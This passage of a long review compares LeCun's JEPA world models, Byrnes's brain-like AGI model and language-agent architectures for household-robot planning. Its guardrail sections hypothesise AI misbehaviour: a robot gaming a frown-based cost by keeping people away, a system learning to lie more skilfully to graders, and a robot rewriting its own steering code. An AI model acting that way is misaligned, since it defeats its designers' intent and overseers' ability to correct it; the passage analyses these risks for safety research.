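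The researchers also compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, a world model that generates video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, whereas V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds. Cosmos also never completed a pick-and-place task. These results support LeCun's case against predicting pixels, at least on speed. They're weaker evidence about the quality of the predictions, because V-JEPA 2 was fast enough to try ten times as many candidate actions per round.

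In the timed comparison, both models looked only one action ahead. Longer tasks worked because people had divided them into stages. For pick-and-place, the researchers supplied three pictures, showing the object in the robot's grip, near its destination, and finally in place. The system worked towards each picture in turn for a fixed number of steps (4, 10 and 4). To make tea this way, a robot would need someone to supply a picture of the saucepan on the hob before the robot had put it there. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

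### LeWorldModel: a small model trained end to end

The V-JEPA 2 team froze the encoder before training the robot's predictor, so the needs of planning could not influence what the encoder represented. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun also co-wrote, trained both parts together from raw pixels. The model has 15 million weights, and one graphics processor can train it in a few hours. It compresses each image into 192 numbers, then uses these and the action to predict the next image's 192 numbers.

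Its training error has only two terms, the squared prediction error and SIGReg, which prevents collapse by pushing the representations towards a standard bell-shaped distribution in all 192 dimensions. Testing this shape directly is difficult, so SIGReg projects the representations onto 1,024 random directions and tests each one-dimensional projection. A theorem guarantees that if the projections match in every direction, the whole distribution matches. Representations that are all the same fail the test. Designers have to tune only the weight of the SIGReg term, whereas the closest earlier method, PLDM, has seven terms and six settings to tune.

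Maes and colleagues also used the cross-entropy method to plan towards a goal shown in a picture. A complete plan took less than a second, up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM, a world model built on a large pretrained image encoder. All the tasks were simulated. LeWorldModel did better than PLDM and DINO-WM at pushing a T-shaped block into position and at moving a two-jointed arm. DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube in three dimensions, and both rivals were better at the easiest task, walking between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that such a simple environment doesn't vary enough to fill a 192-dimensional bell-shaped distribution.

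In a test of whether LeWorldModel registers impossible events, its prediction error rose sharply when an object jumped to another place, but not significantly when an object changed colour. A household robot could treat a sharp rise in this error as a sign that something had gone wrong. In Soar, a programmer had to write a rule that water should be warm after two minutes, whereas a trained world model would predict this without such a rule. The error wouldn't show where the fault was, and LeWorldModel can plan only over short periods, so a two-minute wait is probably too long for it.

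Both systems leave out much of LeCun's cost module. They have no intrinsic cost or critic, and they measure only the distance from the last predicted state to the goal, whereas LeCun's design adds up costs along the way. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) compared the two ways of measuring cost in the two-room environment, and counting the distance at every step worked 8% better than counting it only at the end. Other researchers have begun to add something like a critic. The survey *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes planners that steer towards predicted states with a high value for the task, because a good prediction doesn't show which future is desirable.

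### Hierarchical planning and the configurator

Making tea takes thousands of small movements, and errors build up when a world model feeds its predictions back into itself that many times. LeCun's solution is to stack several JEPAs. The lowest predicts detailed states a moment ahead, and higher ones predict more abstract states further ahead. A high-level "action" is a condition for the level below to satisfy. For instance, the top level might require hot water in four minutes, and a lower level would plan the pan's movements.

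*H-JEPA* (2026) presents a working version, trained end to end, which plans better than a single-level model with a fraction of the computation. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) describes how this version plans. In a four-level version, one prediction covers 5 steps of the environment at the lowest level, then 10, 20 and 40 at the levels above. Planning starts at the top, and each lower level searches for actions whose predicted result, translated into the representation of the level above, is as close as possible to the state that level requires. The search uses gradients, as LeCun proposed, to improve between 25 and 800 random action sequences over 30 to 90 rounds. WARP-JEPA replaces these rounds with a network that proposes good plans in a single pass, much like LeCun's idea of training a policy on finished plans.

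H-JEPA finds its own intermediate states but still needs a picture of the final goal. *FF-JEPA* (2026) removes that requirement for tasks it has been trained on. A second predictor learns which state usually comes next in the task and passes it to the planner as a sub-goal. The results are preliminary and come from one simulated task, pushing the T-shaped block.

These systems do part of the configurator's job, but no published system does all of it. A full configurator would also have to understand a new request, decide which costs matter, and adjust perception and the world model accordingly. LeCun called it the "most mysterious" part of his proposal and left open how it could learn to divide a task into sub-goals. Short-term memory has also had little attention. The robot with the broken kettle needs both, because it has to drop one sub-goal and invent another while remembering that the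 person wanted tea.

### The bet against language models

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), which aims to build AI systems that understand the physical world, remember, and plan with learned world models. In March 2026 the company announced that it had raised about a billion dollars.

The company is partly a bet against large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text. In 2022 LeCun wrote that their common sense was "very shallow", because much of what people know about the physical world isn't in any text. In September 2026 the magazine Alliancy quoted him as calling them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

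Language models have improved greatly since 2022, including at tasks that require exploration and planning. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles in which the player has to discover the rules by acting. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, people can solve every environment, and the best model scored about 0.5% when it came out in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. That makes it hard to argue that systems built on language models can't learn how an unfamiliar environment works. But the puzzles are on a screen and don't test physical common sense, which is the main subject of LeCun's argument. His own approach has yet to show similar breadth, since its best robot results involve moving cups and boxes.

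### Can fixed costs act as guardrails?

LeCun also presents the intrinsic cost as a safety measure. Designers would give dangerous states a high cost, and the agent, which looks for low-cost actions, would avoid danger even in situations nobody had foreseen. He considers this more robust than programming specific behaviours, which can fail when conditions change. To prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors", neither learning nor anyone outside the agent may alter the intrinsic cost. He suggests that the configurator should only be able to change the weights of its terms, because more complex adjustments could make the agent's basic drives hard to control.

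Critics, among them the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, reply that nobody knows how to write the terms. Suppose the robot should avoid upsetting people. The intrinsic cost receives a list of numbers from perception, and somebody has to specify which patterns in it mean that a person is upset. If the designers choose frowns, the robot can lower its cost by keeping people out of the kitchen, so that it sees fewer frowns. If they train a network to recognise distress and then freeze it, the guardrail is only as good as the training examples. Planning adds to the problem, because a search for the lowest cost tends to find the cases where the measure differs from what the designers intended.

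LeCun says that an objective is considerably simpler to engineer than a complete behaviour, which is probably true. But a simpler objective can still be wrong in important ways. Zhu, who isn't writing about safety, also calls designing a suitable reward function an important engineering problem in its own right.

The weights are also a weak point. If the configurator sets the weight of a guardrail term close to zero, the term has almost no effect on the plan, even if the term itself is unchanged. Designers could prevent this by fixing the weights of the guardrail terms as well.

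The other main objection is that the critic learns from experience, so its predictions may come to differ from the intrinsic cost. Suppose everyone the robot has handed a full cup has been pleased, and the critic has learned to give that state a low cost. Then a small child reaches for a cup. If the robot's plan ends when it hands over the cup, the intrinsic cost never assesses the burn that would follow, because only the critic's estimate covers what happens after the plan ends. A longer plan would help if the world model could predict the burn. Otherwise the critic can correct its estimate only after the child has been hurt.

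Experiments can't yet settle the dispute, because V-JEPA 2, LeWorldModel and H-JEPA all plan towards a picture supplied from outside and have no built-in drives to test. LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, and evolution did give people drives that usually make them care about a burned child. In his account of the brain, Byrnes asks how it does this and whether engineers could copy it.

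## Byrnes's two subsystems: what is learned and what is built in

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks people care about a burned child because evolution built certain reactions into a small part of the brain, and the rest of the brain learns under that part's influence. He explains this in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of posts about how to use an artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely if it works on the same principles as the human brain. The neuroscience is his own synthesis, and he doesn't present it as the field's consensus.

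The Common Model and LeCun's design divide an agent by what each part does, while Byrnes first divides it by whether a part has useful content from birth or has to learn it.

### Learning from scratch

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second post of the series, Byrnes says a part of the brain learns from scratch if its outputs are no better than random at first and become useful only through learning during the animal's life. A neural network with random starting weights fits this definition, and so does a blank flash drive. Byrnes claims that more than 90% of the human brain by volume also fits. The cortex (the brain's outer layer) and the striatum (a region beneath it) make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum, at the back, makes up about 10%. He calls these parts the learning subsystem.

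The rest of the brain, chiefly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is the steering subsystem, which works from birth. It consists of many specific rules for specific situations, which Byrnes compares to the lines in tax software that attach a particular form if the customer lives in California. When the animal is cold, the steering subsystem produces goosebumps. When the animal is underfed, it produces hunger, rewards the cortex for getting food, and reduces fertility. Different rewards can also lead animals with similar learning machinery to behave differently. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, and a person's might reward high social status.

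The learning subsystem has a lot of innate structure. Genes supply its learning rules, its large-scale wiring, and settings such as learning speed. The steering subsystem can also change a little. For example, a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it wins. Byrnes regards this circuit as a counter, because it adjusts one number and would not learn more if it were bigger.

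Many skills appear on both sides of the division. Mice see with the visual cortex, which learns, and with the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that is mostly innate. When a dark shape grows overhead, which often means a bird of prey, a brainstem circuit makes the mouse run. The visual cortex may learn to recognise such shapes too, but the genes can't specify in advance which of its neurons will do so, so they can't connect those neurons to the running circuit. In *Two subsystems*, the third post, Byrnes says he would give an AGI two sensory systems for the same reason.

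### One cycle of thought

Within the learning subsystem, Byrnes distinguishes a thought generator from thought assessors. The thought generator is roughly the cortex, and combines the roles of actor and world model. The assessors are small predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, that are mainly in the striatum and the amygdala and work with the steering subsystem.

1. The thought generator produces a thought, such as a plan, a memory or a belief about the surroundings. The senses and the world model limit the options. Someone looking at an empty desk can imagine a cat on it, but can't think that they are seeing one.
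2. Each assessor reads the activity in the thought generator and predicts one of the steering subsystem's signals, such as goosebumps, crying or a sweet taste. One assessor predicts valence, the overall estimate of how good or bad the thought is. Byrnes calls the full set of predictions a scorecard.
3. The steering subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information, for instance about pain and hunger. It then sets the actual valence and triggers any innate reactions.
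4. A thought with high valence persists, and can move muscles and lead to further thoughts. If the valence is very low, the thought generator drops the thought and produces another.
5. The steering subsystem's actual signals return to the learning subsystem. The assessors use them to correct their predictions, and the thought generator learns to produce thoughts with higher valence.

In step 3, the steering subsystem can accept an assessor's prediction or override it. Suppose an animal has learned to avoid a very salty drink and then becomes short of salt. The valence assessor still predicts something bad, but another assessor predicts the taste of salt. The steering subsystem has a built-in rule that salt is good for an animal that lacks it, so it overrides the low valence.

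Byrnes thinks a thought involves a pattern of activity across most of the cortex, so a person can have only one at a time. Someone choosing between the gym and a café imagines one and then the other, and keeps the thought with the higher valence. He cites recordings from rats at a fork in a maze, which suggest that the rats imagine the two routes in turn.

LeCun's intrinsic cost roughly corresponds to the steering subsystem, and his critic to the valence assessor. But LeCun's planner adds up the costs of a series of predicted states, and Byrnes's assessors score the thought itself. In Byrnes's model, the thought of going to the gym to get fit can be rewarding immediately, because the purpose is part of the thought.

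### The broken kettle

Suppose the household robot has a brain-like design and its designers have written steering code with two signals, one for a person who looks pleased and one for a person who looks annoyed. The code contains nothing about tea or kettles. The robot first thinks of itself boiling water to make the person tea. The assessors predict that the person will look pleased, so the thought has high valence and persists.

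Two minutes later the water is still cold. The thought no longer fits what the robot senses, so the robot now thinks that the kettle isn't heating and there will be no tea. The assessors now predict annoyance, and the valence falls. The thought of asking for help comes next and scores a little better. The thought of heating the water in a saucepan scores better still, so it persists and begins to control the robot's arms. When the person smiles at the cup, the steering code sends its signal for a pleased person, and the assessors learn to give the saucepan plan a higher score.

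The account doesn't explain why the thought generator came up with the saucepan, or whether it would suggest checking the refrigerator. Byrnes leaves this to the learning algorithms and deliberately says little about how they work, because he thinks such details would do much more to make AI powerful than to make it safe. Fodor's problem of finding the relevant fact therefore remains within the thought generator.

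### How a part without concepts can reward them

In the example, the steering code rewarded a plan involving a saucepan although it had no concept of saucepans. Adam Marblestone, who worked on neuroscience at Google DeepMind and now heads Convergent Research, used the fear of spiders to explain how this might work in an interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. The steering subsystem has a crude detector for small, dark things that move quickly towards the body, and it makes the person flinch. An assessor learns to predict the flinch from activity in the cortex. Neurons that represent spiders are often active just before a flinch, so the assessor gives them a large weight. Later, the word "spider" activates the same neurons, and the assessor predicts a flinch although there is nothing to see.

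In a simple version of such an assessor, the prediction is a weighted sum of the activity of its input neurons, p = w[1]x[1] + w[2]x[2] + …. After the steering subsystem sends its actual signal, s, each weight changes by η(s − p)x[i], where η is the learning rate. Suppose that η is 0.5, that only the spider neuron is active, with x = 1, and that its weight starts at 0. After one flinch (s = 1) the weight is 0.5, and after a second it is 0.75. If someone then mentions spiders, the assessor predicts 0.75. If the steering subsystem uses this prediction as its signal, s equals p, so the person shudders slightly and the weight stays the same. If it overrides the prediction because there is no spider, s is 0 and the weight falls to 0.375.

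An accepted prediction can also serve as the correct answer for the thought just before it. If thinking about the cellar regularly leads to thinking about spiders, the thought of the cellar becomes unpleasant too. In this way, assessors that predict only a fraction of a second ahead can together respond to distant consequences.

Social instincts are harder to explain. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel ashamed, but nothing in the brainstem can represent an admired scientist, and the profession is too new for evolution to have built in a response to it. The spider assessor learned from a detector that already worked at birth, but it isn't obvious what the equivalent detector for shame would be.

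Marblestone suggests that crude innate cues are enough to start the process. In Byrnes's account of laughter, circuits in the hypothalamus respond to signs of mild danger when the animal is otherwise safe. Researchers have found such circuits in rats by tickling them. A baby laughs at tickling and peekaboo, and an assessor learns what predicts the laughter. As the child's world model grows, the same assessor starts responding to jokes.

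This works for laughter because tickling is easy to detect. Byrnes doubts that the brain could work out when to feel envious from simple processing of sights and sounds. For sympathy, he tentatively suggests that seeing someone else hurt may activate some of the same learned neurons as being hurt oneself. Assessors trained on one's own pain would then respond to the other person's, which could be why people care about the burned child. But Byrnes calls his ideas about social instincts vague speculation and considers the question open.

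### Evidence from neuroscience

If the cortex starts without content, the useful things newborns do must come from elsewhere. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who argue that the cortex doesn't control a baby's eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. He warns that experiments on babies are easy to misread. Two well-known books report that newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, but babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, so the response may not be imitation. Abilities seen at three months may also be learned, since a baby that age has been awake for about four million seconds.

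Byrnes also argues from the brain's wiring. Neurons called granule cells seem to mix incoming signals at random, and if they do, whatever receives the mixed signals has to learn what they mean. The cerebellum alone has about 50 billion of these cells, and Byrnes finds it hard to imagine how a genome of less than a gigabyte could specify all their connections. A small genome could still produce a regular pattern from a simple rule, so it is more persuasive that genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in the corresponding part of the brain. Byrnes isn't sure whether the same has been shown in vertebrates.

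Another argument is that the cortex looks broadly similar throughout, although different areas handle vision, language and movement. A single learning algorithm could produce this variety if each area received different inputs and training signals. Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from years of using the hypothesis to explain facts about the brain without reaching a dead end. That gives him a reason to continue, but it isn't an independent test of the hypothesis.

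Marblestone adds evidence about the steering subsystem. In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues found that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types. This fits the idea that evolution put many specific instructions in these regions and a more uniform learning machine elsewhere. Other laboratories have found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that contribute to loneliness and mating.

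A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it, and some of its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory. This response stops when the bird sings to a mate. Its reward therefore depends on both something it has learned and the social situation. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. This is consistent with each kind training a different assessor.

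None of this shows that thought assessors exist in the human brain. Marblestone writes that the theory is "far from validated in its details", and he told Patel that it is hard to say what the next experiment should be. But he thinks it points to a gap in AI research, which has concentrated much more on network architectures and learning rules than on what networks learn to optimise. Developers tend to choose mathematically simple goals, such as predicting the next word, whereas evolution may have produced the equivalent of a lot of code that gives different parts of the brain different training signals at different ages. He proposes comparing the steering circuits of related species whose social instincts differ.

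### Objections and replies

Many evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, would reject the claim that the cortex starts without content. They think evolution built specialised modules for things such as the behaviour of physical objects, which could explain why people everywhere make the same mistakes in beginners' physics. Byrnes replies that everyone has a similar learning algorithm and spent their childhood picking up similar objects, which would explain the shared mistakes equally well. Other researchers suggest that evolution has in effect already trained the cortex, since newborn animals can do so much. Byrnes replies that the brainstem could be responsible for those abilities.

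Byrnes is less sure about social instincts. He accepts that if nobody can explain how crude signals attach to social concepts, there may be innate machinery specifically for thinking about people. Engineers can start an AI's network with random weights whether or not babies' brains start that way. But if part of human kindness depends on innate structure in the cortex, copying the circuits of the hypothalamus won't reproduce it.

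A reader asked Byrnes why the brain would need separate assessors when the thought generator already gets feedback. He answers that the two have conflicting jobs. The thought generator looks for plans that score well, and the assessors have to score them accurately. If one training signal adjusted both, the easiest way to raise the scores would be to make the assessors score every plan highly. This is a strong argument for training them separately and a specific reason to worry about end-to-end training. It doesn't show that they occupy separate regions of the brain, and Byrnes has deleted an earlier description of some of the anatomy after deciding it was mostly wrong. The assessors can also read everything in the thought generator, so there is little encapsulation between them, and the narrow interface is instead the scorecard that goes to the steering subsystem.

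It is also doubtful whether current language models fit the scheme. Their weights normally stay fixed after training, whereas a brain keeps learning. Byrnes does not regard a language model as a thought generator without assessors, because it learns to imitate text written by people who had all the parts working together. He would expect a person whose assessors and steering subsystem approved of every thought to talk without any inhibitions, and language models don't behave like that. Language models that developers train on human ratings loosely resemble the scheme, since the ratings provide part of the steering.

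Byrnes's main reply is that language models won't become AGI. He thinks AGI needs continual learning or something very like it, and that benchmarks reward book knowledge while hiding weaknesses in long, independent projects. His point about benchmarks is less convincing for interactive tests such as ARC-AGI-3. Marblestone acknowledges that if large language models are enough, Byrnes's model has little bearing on AI safety.

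### What designers could and could not write

If someone builds a brain-like AGI, its designers would write most of the steering part themselves. Byrnes expects them to include curiosity, because a system that knows nothing about the world needs some reason to explore it. Sympathy and guilt seem unnecessary for intelligence, since high-functioning sociopaths can reason and plan well without the usual social feelings. Designers could also invent drives that no animal has, such as a reward for increasing a bank balance. That reward would stop working as intended once the AI was capable enough to raise the balance by borrowing money or hacking into the bank.

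Byrnes therefore expects developers, by default, to copy the learning subsystem, add curiosity and whatever drive suits their product, and leave out sympathy because nobody knows how it works. Jeff Hawkins, who divides the brain in a similar way, is less worried and argues that a copy of the cortex would have no goals of its own. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex alone, so the risk depends on the steering subsystem that developers attach to it.

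Designers could read every line of the steering code, but the learned part would be an enormous collection of unlabelled numbers. In Soar, a programmer can write a rule about saucepans because "saucepan" is a symbol that a programmer chose. In a brain-like AGI, nobody could write code that refers to the system's concept of a saucepan, or of a person's wellbeing, without first finding that concept among the numbers, and early in training it wouldn't exist yet. Designers could choose only the signals that the assessors learn to predict. The household robot's designers wanted it to care about people, but they wrote a detector for pleased and annoyed faces, which has the same weakness as LeCun's use of frowns in the intrinsic cost.

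Having people do the steering wouldn't solve this. A system running at human speed might have ten thoughts a second, far too many for anyone to grade. People could grade its actions instead, but they could punish only the lies they noticed, so the system might learn to lie more skilfully.

The steering part wouldn't necessarily protect itself either. It has no goals or understanding of the world, and it applies the same fixed rules to every scorecard. If the robot considered rewriting its own steering code and the assessors predicted that this would please a person, the steering part could approve the plan. Designers who wanted the steering code to be as unalterable as LeCun's intrinsic cost would need another way to enforce that.

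## Language agents: modules built around a trained model

In a language agent, the learned part and the hand-written part are easy to tell apart. The learned part is a large language model, a network that continues a piece of text. The hand-written part is ordinary software, called a harness, which controls what text the model receives and how its output is used.

The model can only write, so it acts through tools. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a review of AI for chemists, describes how this works. The model writes the name of a tool and its inputs. The harness recognises this text, runs the tool, and returns the result to the model. The tool might be a web search, a calculator or a program that moves a robot's arm.

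The model also carries nothing over from one call to the next. Its weights normally stay the same while the agent works, and its only other source of information is the text of the current call. If an agent has to remember that somebody wanted tea, the harness must store that fact and include it in the text of later calls.

### CoALA: memories, actions and decisions

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposed CoALA, a common way to describe these agents. The researchers took its types of memory from cognitive architectures such as Soar, and they argue that a language model resembles a very large set of Soar's rules. A rule pairs a condition with an action. Similarly, a language model receives a text X and gives every possible continuation Y a probability, P(Y | X), and the system draws one continuation from that distribution. People did not have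 to write the model's "rules" by hand, but they cannot read them as they can Soar's.

The four memories work as follows:

- Working memory belongs to the harness, which copies some of its contents into a template to make each prompt, then sorts the model's answer into separate items and stores them.
- Episodic memory keeps a log of earlier decision cycles.
- Semantic memory may start as a copy of an encyclopedia, and the agent can add notes of its own.
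- Procedural memory is partly in the model's weights and partly in the agent's code.

An agent's external actions affect the world, for instance by moving an arm or sending a message, while its internal actions affect only its memories. The internal actions are retrieval, which copies something from long-term memory into working memory; reasoning, which uses the model to update working memory based on its current contents; and learning, which writes to long-term memory. Learning in this sense doesn't require any training. For example, after failing at a household task, an agent called Reflexion can write itself a note such as "there is no dishwasher in kitchen", which its harness includes in later prompts.

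Each decision cycle begins with planning. The agent uses retrieval and reasoning to propose one or more actions, evaluates them if there are several, and selects one. It then carries out that action, which is either an external action or a learning action, observes the result, and starts again.

Many agents use only part of this scheme. SayCan, a kitchen robot from 2022, has a fixed list of 551 skills, such as finding an apple. A language model rates how useful each skill would be, and a separately trained function estimates whether it would work in the current situation. SayCan has no memory for facts or events. ReAct, from the same year, writes a thought and then a single action, with no evaluation in between. Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, writes a small program for each new skill, tests it, and saves it to a library if it works. Later programs can call earlier ones, so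 a program for fighting a zombie can use the one for making a sword. Voyager did worse when its developers removed the library.

### The broken kettle in a language agent

Suppose the household robot has a harness with all four memories and a separate model that turns camera images into text. The table shows one way it could deal with the kettle.

| Stage | What the language model does | What the harness does |
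|---|---|---|
| Request | Proposes filling the kettle and switching it on | Stores the goal and sends it to the model with a description of the kitchen |
| First action | Writes the names of the tools and their inputs | Runs the motor programs and takes a new reading after two minutes |
| Noticing the fault | Concludes that the kettle isn't heating | Puts the goal, the recent actions and "water cold, light off" in one prompt |
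| Remembering | Writes a search request for something that can heat water | Searches the long-term memories and returns a record of a saucepan in the cupboard |
| Proposing | Suggests using the pan, checking the refrigerator or asking for help | Stores the three proposals |
| Evaluating | Predicts the result of each proposal and gives it a score | Calls the model once for each proposal and picks the highest score |
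| Second action | Names the hob and a setting | Checks that the robot has permission to use the hob, then turns it on |
| Learning | Writes a note that the kettle is broken | Saves the note in semantic memory |

A language model could also plausibly suggest the refrigerator here, because it has learned from a great deal of text about power cuts. A Soar programmer would have to write a rule about cold water. For general knowledge, learning from text is the most practical answer so far to Fodor's problem of finding the relevant fact.

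The same problem arises with facts that only this robot has recorded. The model can use the record of the saucepan only if the harness finds it, and Sumers and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers had done too little work on recall that adapts to the situation. The harness could instead put every record into every prompt, but *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) cites evidence that agents perform worse when the text becomes very long.

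### One model in several roles

In the table, a single language model plans, predicts, evaluates and manages memory. Its weights stay the same, and only the prompt changes. If a diagram of the robot shows a planner, a critic and a memory manager as three boxes, the boxes represent three functional roles of one mechanism.

The web agent in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) has modules for planning, evaluation and memory. At each step, the planning module writes a thought and an action. After the agent acts, the evaluation module writes a reflection on the result, and the memory module stores the thought, action and reflection for the next step.

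The harness controls what each call can see, so the interfaces between such roles are real. For example, it can show the critic a plan without the planner's reasons. But the roles share the same weights, and the harness can't hide what is in them. If the model has wrongly learned that a plastic jug can go on a hob, it may propose the jug as planner and then approve it as critic.

Separate calls can still help, as Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023) found in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*. Their starting point was that language models planning a route often tried to move between unconnected rooms, yet correctly called such a move impossible when asked about it on its own. The 2025 journal version, *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, reports that models can often perform the separate functions of planning but struggle to coordinate them.

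Their system, the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP), leaves the coordination to the harness. It calls the model in six roles, each with its own instructions and at most three examples:

1. The TaskDecomposer sets an intermediate goal.
2. The Actor proposes several actions.
3. The Monitor checks them against the rules of the task. If an action breaks a rule, the Monitor explains why and the Actor tries again.
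4. The Predictor describes the state that each action would lead to.
5. The Evaluator estimates how many steps would remain from there to the goal.
6. The Orchestrator decides whether the agent has reached the goal.

To look further ahead, the harness repeats the proposal, checking and prediction steps from each predicted state, and requests evaluations only for the final states. It then takes the first action on the path to the best of these. With two actions per state and a search two actions deep, choosing one action takes six predictions and four evaluations, plus the proposals and checks.

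The researchers compare these roles to regions of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. They liken the Monitor to the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps detect conflicts, the Predictor and Evaluator to the orbitofrontal cortex, and the TaskDecomposer and Orchestrator to the anterior prefrontal cortex. The comparison is only about function, since the brain regions are physically separate and MAP's roles share the same weights. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) treats MAP as an example of a template, a set of roles that designers can borrow from cognitive science and fill with language models.

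Mondal and colleagues tested MAP with GPT-4 on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. They reworded the puzzle to look nothing like the original, so GPT-4 was unlikely to be able to rely on solutions in its training data. With three disks, MAP solved nearly seven times as many problems as GPT-4 did when simply asked for a solution, and MAP made no illegal moves. It also did better than several copies of GPT-4 debating the answer, and better than an earlier method that searched a tree of possibilities without a Monitor.

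MAP did less well on harder problems. It solved 24% of a set of problems about transporting goods, while the best alternative in the main comparison solved 17%. On a set about stacking blocks, in which the objects and actions had misleading names, MAP solved 27.4% and the best alternative 10.6%. Tree search was too expensive for these problems, so the researchers ran MAP without it.

They also removed parts of MAP one at a time on the three-disk puzzle. Without the Monitor, 31% of the moves were illegal, compared with none when they removed other parts. Removing the tree search or the TaskDecomposer also lowered the number of solved problems. These ablations removed calls to the model without changing the network itself. The Monitor result shows that GPT-4 followed the rules more reliably when the harness made it check them separately, but not that GPT-4 contains a distinct part for checking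 rules.

### Coding agents on ARC-AGI-3

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models can do much more reasoning before they act. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested whether they still benefit from parts that a designer imposes. He used the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, the puzzles in which a player has to discover the rules by acting. The agent was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and he compared four sets of requirements:

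- Textual: the agent keeps a written description of how the game works.
- Executable: it also keeps a program that simulates the game, and another that plans with it.
- Simplification: the harness also tells it repeatedly to replace special cases in the program with general rules.
- Verification: it also has to test its simulator against everything it has seen so far. A checking program replays the recorded actions in the simulator, and every cell of each predicted 64-by-64 picture has to match the real one. The agent also receives templates for its programs.

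All four agents could write and run code, so the textual agent could write a quick simulation too. The experiment therefore tests whether requiring a permanent simulator helps, not whether access to code does.

Rodionov ran each agent with two models and two settings for reasoning effort, playing every game once. The score combines how many levels the agent completed with how few actions it needed compared with people.

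| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The newer model and the higher effort improved every agent, often by more than the requirements did. Having to keep a simulator lowered the score in three of the four rows. Rodionov suggests that with GPT-5.5, keeping the simulator took effort away from playing the game. The verification agent scored highest in every row, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as much computation as the textual agent. It also had templates and supporting programs, so its advantage may not come from the checks alone.

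In a follow-up using a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the textual and verification agents both completed all 183 levels. The textual agent took 41% fewer actions than the human baseline and scored 96.0. The verification agent scored 98.8 but used more than three times as much compute. A strong enough model could therefore finish these games without being required to use a simulator or run checks.

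Verification's lead over the textual agent was 5.0, 13.1, 6.8 and 2.3 points in the main study, going down the table, and 6.6 points at xhigh and 2.8 at the highest setting in the follow-up. These leads show no steady trend, and scores near 100 leave little room for a lead, so the results don't establish that verification stops being useful as models improve.

Single runs are also unreliable. With GPT-5.5 at xhigh, the verification agent scored only 4.8 on one game, but it scored between 48 and 100 on the same game in the other three settings. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both released after the public games, so their training data may have included those games.

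### The same model in a different harness

Rodionov also changed the harness while keeping the same model. With GPT-5.5 at xhigh, the verification agent's score rose from 74.8 to 82.0 after two changes. When the agent lost a game after spending many actions on a level, the harness now prompted it to look for evidence it had missed and make a different plan. The program that connected the agent to the game also ran faster. The gain is larger than any difference between the four agents in that row of the table. But each version played each game only once, and Rodionov didn't test the two changes separately, so it is unclear which one helped or how much of the gain was luck.

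A score on a long task measures a model and a harness together, which makes published scores hard to compare. Upreti and colleagues give the example of SWE-bench Pro, a test for programming agents that standardises the harness and uses tasks that had been held back. When it came out, leading agents scored at least 15 points lower on it than on an earlier test, SWE-bench Verified. Upreti and colleagues think the earlier scores partly reflected the harnesses and the choice of tasks. The new tasks are also more complex, so the drop doesn't show how much the harness contributed.

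### Training prediction into the model

If better models can do without some outer parts, developers might deliberately train the functions of those parts into the model. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, did this for prediction and evaluation. They trained a small language model of about two billion weights to write a short forecast before it acts. The forecast describes the likely result of the agent's plan and gives the chance of success as a percentage. The same network writes the forecast and chooses the action, so the agent has no separate world model or critic.

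The training had three stages:

1. The researchers took a large collection of recorded agent tasks and inserted forecasts at random points. Another language model wrote each forecast after seeing how the task really continued. The small model then learned to predict the whole text, including the forecasts, from what came before.
2. It practised on a smaller, selected set of examples in which the forecasts had a fixed format.
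3. It attempted tasks itself, and the training program rewarded both its forecasts and its actions.

In the third stage, a forecast earns a reward if the events it predicts occur. The stated chance of success, q, earns I − (q − I)², where I is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A stated chance of 80% earns 0.96 if the answer is right and −0.64 if it is wrong. A stated chance of 30% earns −0.09 if the answer is wrong. For any given plan, stating the true chance of success earns the most on average.

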